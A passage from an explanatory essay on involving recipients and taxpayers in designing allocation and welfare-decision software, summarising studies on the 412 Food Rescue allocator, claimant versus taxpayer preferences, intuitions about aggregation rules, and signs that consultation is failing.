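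The researchers recruited three staff members, people from eight recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. Over a year, participants attended up to five individual sessions, and some also attended a workshop. Each person first compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty rate and the date of their last donation. Software used the answers to learn how much weight that person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and they later chose whichever model represented them better. Of the 15 who reached that stage, ten chose the model that the software had learned.

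For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. Lee and colleagues report that the participants decided voting power should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46% of it to the staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

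The two-group example can show what the Borda rule does with these weights. Suppose everyone in a category ranks the three allocations the same way:

| Voters | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | (1, 12) | (3, 8) | (5, 4) |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | (5, 4) | (3, 8) | (1, 12) |
| Volunteers | 19 | (3, 8) | (5, 4) | (1, 12) |
| Donors | 11 | (3, 8) | (1, 12) | (5, 4) |

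If only first choices counted, (1, 12) would win with 46 votes. Under the Borda rule, (3, 8) wins because nobody ranks it last. It gets 130 points, against 103 for (1, 12) and 67 for (5, 4). The method doesn't require anyone to compare welfare between people, but it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

Lee and colleagues then ran the finished allocator on 1,760 past donations.

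| | Dispatchers | New allocator | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organizations (Gini, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Share of donations going to the half that got least | about 5% | about 20% | Not reported |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% | Not reported |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | Not reported |

In simulations, the new allocator spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. The software accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organization accepts, but dispatchers may have known of other obstacles. In practice, a dispatcher would also make the final choice from the top 12 recommendations.

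We can't tell from the comparison how much participation contributed. The old allocations came from overworked staff who tended to pick organizations they had used recently. A rule that a designer wrote alone might also have done better than those allocations, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

The interviews are better evidence for involving people. All the participants said that including several groups made the allocator and the organization seem fairer. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the models showed that many didn't. But one volunteer trusted the organization less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Her reaction may be as useful as the praise, since it reflected a real difference in priorities.

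How the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member favored income and poverty when she wrote a scoring rule, but when she compared pairs of organizations, she thought about daily operations and favored travel time. She kept the model learned from her comparisons. Another participant kept his written rule because he thought policy should rest on principles, although it matched only 76% of his own answers and the learned model matched 90%.

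The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so the staff of pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf. The operator's staff also kept almost half the votes, with about 15 each, compared with three for each person from a recipient organization.

### What claimants and taxpayers want

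In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well other people can speak for recipients. They asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept software that decides on welfare benefits faster than civil servants but wrongly rejects more applicants. Some participants answered for themselves. Among the others, claimants answered as they thought taxpayers would, and taxpayers answered as they thought claimants would.

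The first two experiments used a scale from 0 (definitely a civil servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

| | US sample | British sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Extra wrong rejections people accepted for a decision one week faster | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants' answers were | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
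| Non-claimants' error about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' error about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (could be chance) |

In both countries, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the software decide, and non-claimants underestimated that reluctance. The British participants earned a small payment for each accurate guess, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the error. Dong and colleagues also found no evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they knew a claimant, had claimed other benefits in the past or expected to claim soon.

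In the third experiment, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising because governments often defend such software by saying it pays claimants sooner.

Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. The British results support this, but the American ones are less clear. In the first experiment, the two groups misjudged each other by similar amounts. In the third, claimants underestimated how much non-claimants cared about accuracy by 8 points, which is about as large as non-claimants' biggest error. The evidence that the two groups want different things is stronger than the evidence that one understands the other better.

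Dong and colleagues also told half of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a civil servant. These participants believed it, but they were no more willing than the others to accept the software. Operators should therefore offer appeals to correct mistakes, without expecting them to increase acceptance.

### Whose views should count

A gap of six points out of 100 is modest, but an ordinary opinion poll would hide most of it. In a sample where one person in five is a claimant, the average is 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 from the claimants'. An agency that tunes its software to that average mostly follows the views of people who don't use the service.

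Taxpayers have a claim to be heard because they pay for the benefits and many will need them one day. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) argues that software that maximizes one objective almost always creates winners and losers, because people want different things, and that only public debate and binding collective decisions can settle what it should maximize. That is a good argument for letting elected bodies set the outer limits, but it leaves open how to weigh a claimant's view against a taxpayer's inside those limits.

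One solution is to ask taxpayers and recipients different questions. How much to spend is mainly for taxpayers to decide, through their representatives. Once the budget is fixed, moving a call from one mother to another costs taxpayers nothing, so recipients should have more say over what counts as a benefit, which mistakes are worst and which setting within the range to use. Both groups should be asked about some choices, such as whether to use faster software that saves public money but rejects more eligible claimants. The agency should then publish the two groups' answers separately and explain any decision that goes against the claimants.

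Giving recipients more say doesn't remove the conflict, because they also compete with each other. Asha and Chitra are both recipients but have reasons to want different values of γ. A panel of mothers who already get calls would probably like the current rule. The operator should also invite women who would get a call only under a setting it rejected, and women who have dropped out. This takes effort, since people who have stopped listening are the hardest to reach by phone.

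Before anyone argues over whose view should win, staff should check whether the disagreement changes the allocation. In the two-group example, if taxpayers favor a γ of 0.6 and claimants favor 1.2, both values give (3, 8). If taxpayers instead favor 0.3, their value gives (1, 12), and somebody has to choose between the two allocations.

### Show people allocations

Hardly anyone has a view about γ, but most people can say which of three plans they prefer. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, used this approach to compare the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' results. American participants imagined that a local health department was choosing between three proposals for three groups of equal size. In one case, the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

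| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Participants picked the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, while others also saw charts. The option with the highest sum covers the largest area in an area chart, and the option with the highest product is the box with the largest volume in a three-dimensional chart. Participants gave 216 answers in each version for cases where maximizing the sum and maximizing the product select different options.

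| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Three-dimensional | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |

The product beat the sum every time, even with the chart that Moore and colleagues designed to match the sum. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task. When both rules favored the same proposal, people without a chart picked it in only 42% of answers, not far above the third that guessing would produce. With the area chart, they picked it in 73%. If an operator consults recipients with a table of numbers, their answers may mostly reflect confusion.

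Designers should be careful about what they conclude from this, because the word "compromise" can lead people to look for something that every group can accept. In the example above, maximin and the product both pick proposal three, so that example alone can't distinguish between them. However, Moore and colleagues report that people preferred the product in a separate comparison with maximin.

Participants saw how much each group would gain but not how well off it was to begin with, so the result supports sharing gains evenly but doesn't show that people want to prioritize the worse off. If every group already had 100 units of welfare and the product rule multiplied final levels instead of gains, proposal two would win under both rules, because 101 × 201 × 201 is larger than 151 × 151 × 151.

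A different rule fit people's choices best in another task. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests, having seen how much each guest would enjoy each drink. Maximin described the choices best, followed by the sum and a dislike of inequality. When participants learned that they would be among those affected, they moved toward the sum. The study didn't test the product, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. But if an agency cites one experiment as "what the public wants", its choice of question has probably determined the answer. The agency would do better to ask about its own resource in several versions of the question and see which allocations people choose in all of them.

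The choice of rule may also matter less often than the debate suggests. When Moore and colleagues generated proposals with random outcomes between 1 and 101, the sum and the product gave different results in about 17% of cases. A designer can check how often the rules differ on an operator's past data, and a consultation can then focus on the cases where people's answers would change the decision.

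### Signs that the arrangement is failing

An arrangement can formally divide the choice while one party makes all the decisions in practice. Four signs of this are easy to find in an operator's records, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff change settings after they know the results | They found a real error | Whether the same kind of person moves up each time |
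| Reasons are copied from form to form | The sites really are alike | Whether the stated facts are true at each site |
| Nobody ever changes the default | All the settings give the same list | How many people would move under another setting |
| No appeal ever succeeds | The records are accurate | How many people appealed, and who decided |

The last sign, a year without a successful appeal, means little if there were few appeals. Suppose one appeal in 20 deserves to succeed. With 20 appeals, the chance that none deserves to is 36%. With 100 appeals, it falls below 1%, so if none succeeds, somebody should look at how the panel works. If there are no appeals, recipients may not know they can make one.

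Consultation can fail in a similar way. Since 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used software to score the risk of child maltreatment in families reported to its hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official documents, in which the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings about the project. But the documents don't show the county receiving, considering or even rejecting the concerns that researchers recorded among affected families. An operator can avoid this by publishing what people asked for, what it did about each request and why.

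*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without results may cause "participation fatigue". If 40 mothers come to the first meeting and six to the fourth, the operator should call the other 34 and ask why they stopped coming, rather than assume they are satisfied.
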